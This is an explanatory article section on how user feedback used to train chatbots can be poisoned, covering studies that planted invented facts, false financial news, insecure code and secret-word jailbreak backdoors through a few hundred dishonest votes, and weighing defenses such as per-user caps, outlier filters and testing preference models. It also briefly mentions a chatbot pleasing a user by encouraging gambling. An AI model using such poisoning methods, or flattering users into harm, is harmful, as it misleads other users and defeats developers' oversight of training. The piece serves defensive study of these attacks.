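In the shopping experiment, better feedback made a bigger difference than the choice of route. When Liang and colleagues told customers whether their purchase had the feature they needed before asking for feedback, usefulness rose to 0.18 on both routes. They then tested two chatbots on 200 people. One had been trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and the other with DPO on feedback given after customers learned the outcome. Satisfaction right after the chat was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second. Once people learned whether the product suited them, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, and 64% of people who used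 the first chatbot regretted their decision, compared with 23% for the second.

A company could also reveal a failed booking within minutes by showing users the outcome. Showing the outcome would be much harder in therapy conversations, where a user might feel grateful for months after the chatbot encouraged them to keep gambling, before the losses became clear.

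## One user who votes to plant a falsehood

Honest feedback can make a chatbot worse, but a user can also vote dishonestly to change what it tells everyone else. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies. A few hundred of these votes made a small language model favor invented facts, false financial news and insecure code.

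A user can vote only on replies the chatbot produces, so the attacker writes a prompt that makes it give a true answer on some attempts and a false one on others, then votes for the false one. In trials of this step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model gave the false answer 47% of the time and GPT-5 43%. Training on the votes makes the false answer more likely, and because all users share the same weights, it can then appear when someone else asks an ordinary question.

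### What 200 votes changed

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with Qwen 2.5 as a check. The attacker supplied 200 (10%) of the 2,000 rated replies in the training set, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. Hillel and colleagues then tested the model on new questions without the attacker's instructions.

One falsehood was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. When the model had to choose between a false statement about wags and a true one, it chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 65% after. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in one day, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.

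These falsehoods rarely carried over to open questions such as "What is a wag?" The model went back to its original answers even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

Insecure code spread much more easily. The attacker rewarded programs that don't check a server's security certificate, so an eavesdropper can intercept the data. With only 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the programs the model wrote in response to open requests had this flaw. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to overturn what it knows. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed in any of the three cases, so a company relying on such tests would have missed the attack.

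One person could supply 10% of the feedback only in a small product. In Google's internal coding chat, 200 dishonest votes would have equaled the number of real ratings collected in nine weeks. At Meta, 200 fake hearts would have been 0.2% of the 100,000 used to train P[Love].

A small share of poisoned feedback can still be enough to plant a falsehood. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time. They think the ordinary feedback did little to counteract the attack because it was about other subjects. In a real product, honest users would also ask about the S&P 500 and might reward accurate answers. A falsehood about a small company or a private individual would probably meet less contrary feedback.

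### No preference model stood in between

Hillel and colleagues used KTO and repeated the experiment on invented facts with DPO. Both methods train the language model directly on feedback, so *LLM Hypnosis* doesn't show whether the same votes would plant a falsehood if they were used to train a separate preference model first.

The DPO results also suggest that direct methods differ. DPO's effect looks much weaker than the other method's, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar limit. After DPO training with 10% poisoned pairs, models had learned to prefer the attacker's replies to the alternatives, but that preference carried over only partly to what they wrote, possibly because DPO rewards a wider gap in likelihood between two replies, which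 can grow without making the preferred reply likely.

### How a preference model can dilute an attack

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attack on the preference-model route. Their attacker is an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two replies as better, so that the chatbot will behave safely until someone types the secret word. This kind of hidden behavior is called a backdoor. They tested the attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using about 42,500 of Anthropic's public comparisons.

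The preference model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, cut the smaller model's accuracy at picking the safer reply from 73% to 42% when the secret word was present. Changing the tuned model took about 5%, or more than 2,100 comparisons, which Pappu and colleagues describe as a relatively large amount of poisoned data. But 3% was enough if tuning made two passes over the prompts or the attacker concentrated on one topic, such as murder. If the 5% figure applied to P[Love]'s million training conversations, attackers would need 50,000 fake hearts.

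The preference model makes the attack harder because the attacker's votes no longer directly affect the language model. During tuning, the language model writes new replies that the attacker can neither choose nor label, so a falsehood can earn a high score only if the language model writes it.

Suppose, for illustration, that poisoning adds 3 points to the preference model's score for a bad reply. According to the exact solution for the tuned model, with $\eta = 1$, the odds of that reply then rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20.

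| Bad reply | Rate before tuning | Rate after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact, in answer to an ordinary question | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Insecure code, in answer to an ordinary request | 20% | 83% |
| Invented fact, in answer to the attacker's own prompt | 50% | 95% |

The invented fact stays rare in answers to ordinary questions, but insecure code becomes the usual output. A preference model therefore gives little protection against an attacker who promotes a bad behavior the base model already shows.

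The last row matters if the company reuses users' prompts for practice, as Meta and OpenAI have done. The attacker's prompt makes the model write the falsehood about half the time, and the poisoned preference model rewards that answer. Training could then spread the falsehood to ordinary questions, much as it can on the direct route. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the company reuses prompts and doesn't check for dishonest labels. If the practice prompts came from staff instead, the secret word would never appear during tuning. None of these studies tested the attack from *LLM Hypnosis* through a preference model, with or without reused prompts.

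Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, give a rough idea of how common a reply must already be for such an attack to work. The attacker adds comparisons that favor praise or criticism of a target such as Coca-Cola or refugees. Poisoning 1–5% of the comparisons made the preference model strongly favor such replies. After three rounds of best-of-N sampling with 32 replies per prompt, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded. But the attacker had also poisoned the earlier supervised fine-tuning data. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning only the preference model would work if the language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its replies.

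That threshold is plausible. If 5% of replies mention the target, about 81% of groups of 32 will contain at least one that does, so the preference model will usually have one to pick. If only 0.001% do, about one group in 3,000 will contain one.

### Choosing which votes to corrupt

The direct route isn't always easier to attack. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* reports that DPO also needed 4–5% poisoned data when the attacker corrupted comparisons at random, but only 0.5% when the attacker chose the comparisons with the most influence on training. Rando and Tramèr tried a similar selection, and it made little difference to the poisoned preference model.

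To choose the best comparisons for the DPO attack, the attacker needs a copy of the model trained on clean data. A substitute model might not work, because the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for two other models. Attacks without a secret word were also much harder. Making the model harmful in general required poisoning about 25% of the data, even with chosen examples. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* needed much less, presumably because it promoted one narrow claim or habit at a time.

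Attacks are also becoming more efficient. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how to produce the same corrupted preference model with fewer false labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them, but its method flips selected existing ones instead. A skilled attacker may therefore need to corrupt a smaller share of the comparisons than the experiments with random examples suggest.

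A preference model's tolerance of random mistakes is a poor guide to this risk. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), random errors in 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for chosen and rejected replies, and the same drop in a larger model took errors in 33%. Rando and Tramèr could mislead a preference model by corrupting only 0.5% of the labels, because a single attacker's votes all push in the same direction, while random errors mostly cancel out.

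### Poisoning two stages at once

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026) supports the case for a preference model but also exposes a weakness. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues planted a secret phrase that unlocks harmful answers in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the DPO data alone made the attack work every time on the smallest model, while poisoning 5% of the preference model's data alone almost never worked.

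They also poisoned 90 of the refusal examples, or 2%, in the earlier supervised fine-tuning. On its own, this had no lasting effect, because clean preference training suppressed the harmful answers. Combined with a poisoned preference model, it worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. The fine-tuning examples taught the model to write the harmful answers, and the preference model then rewarded them.

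This conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's statement that their attack works even when the earlier fine-tuning data is clean. In their main experiments they poisoned some of that data, so the 5% figure may understate how hard it is to attack through the preference model alone.

A company that fine-tunes on praised chats and then trains a preference model on the same users' votes gives an attacker access to both stages. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest using a different source of data for each stage. They tested part of this idea by having a clean preference model choose among replies from a poisoned language model. The preference model picked few of the attacker's replies until they made up most of the options.

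### Caps and filters

The simplest defense is to limit how much each user contributes. This works both for training a preference model and for fine-tuning on conversations, but the limit has to be low. OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per user for its 2022 models would have allowed as many examples as the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* used. With a limit of ten, the same attacker would need 20 accounts.

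None of these studies measured how well caps protect a model trained on votes. The nearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that about a thousand votes could change the rankings if the site had no defenses. It concludes that measures developed with the site's team substantially raise the cost of an attack. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a method that needs only hundreds of votes and calls for stronger protections than the ones it tested.

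Differential privacy can also limit an attacker's influence, but only if the cap is low. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ per record, an attacker's 200 votes could change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to $e^{100}$, which is effectively no protection.

Researchers have measured outlier checks more thoroughly, with mostly poor results. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* covers three kinds, which look for unusual internal representations, unusual gradients or examples that are hard to fit. All three missed most of the poisoned data. Removing the 10% of examples easiest to fit caught about 60% of the specially chosen poisoned examples, but few of the randomly chosen ones. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, statistical checks caught at most 8.6% of poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones.

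Checking all of a user's votes together works better against some attackers than checking each vote separately. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a classifier to recognize unsafe messages when half the users were trolls who usually gave false labels. Without filtering, the classifier got 31% of test messages wrong. Removing individual suspicious labels reduced the error rate to 19%. Removing users who often disagreed with the classifier's predictions, along with the remaining suspicious labels, reduced it to 12%.

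But the filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when trolls submitted only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* might be similarly hard to catch, since their votes are consistent and there are few other votes on such an obscure subject to compare them with. The attacker's prompts look odd, so a filter on prompts might work better, but Hillel and colleagues didn't test one. They also note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

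Another option is to have several people rate each reply. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, used a statistical model to infer the correct labels from such ratings. This worked even when most raters were trolls, as long as the trolls behaved consistently. But usually only one user sees each chatbot reply, so the company would have to show private conversations to other people.

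New training methods may also help. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from October 2026, proposes versions of DPO that should withstand a limited number of false labels. According to the paper, earlier research left a gap in defenses against targeted attacks on preference data that has already been collected.

### Testing the preference model before using it

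With a separate preference model, engineers can check the effect of a new batch of votes before the chatbot changes. If the batch raises the score for insecure code, they can hold it back. If they fine-tune directly on user conversations, they can run similar tests only after training the language model, though still before releasing it.

Ordinary accuracy tests won't find a hidden attack. With 10% of their training data poisoned, Rando and Tramèr's preference models still scored about 74% on clean comparisons, because the tests didn't contain the secret word. A test of known facts has the same weakness, since nobody would think to include a question about wags. A fact test would also work badly with a preference model like P[Love], which was poor at judging facts even without an attack.

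Engineers might find more by comparing how the new and previous preference models score the same replies, then tracing the votes behind any sharp increases. None of these studies measured how often this would catch an attack. The separate safety model that Meta used to offset adversarial examples in P[Love]'s data would probably miss a false headline about the stock market.

If the company finds suspect votes before tuning the chatbot, it can discard them and retrain only the preference model. Once the chatbot has learned from the preference model's scores, further training on honest votes may not remove the falsehood. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that training on clean preference data had deactivated their backdoor without removing it.

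Retraining also depends on finding all the attacker's votes. If a company separates feedback from users' IDs, as Anthropic does, it may struggle to link one suspicious vote to the other 199.
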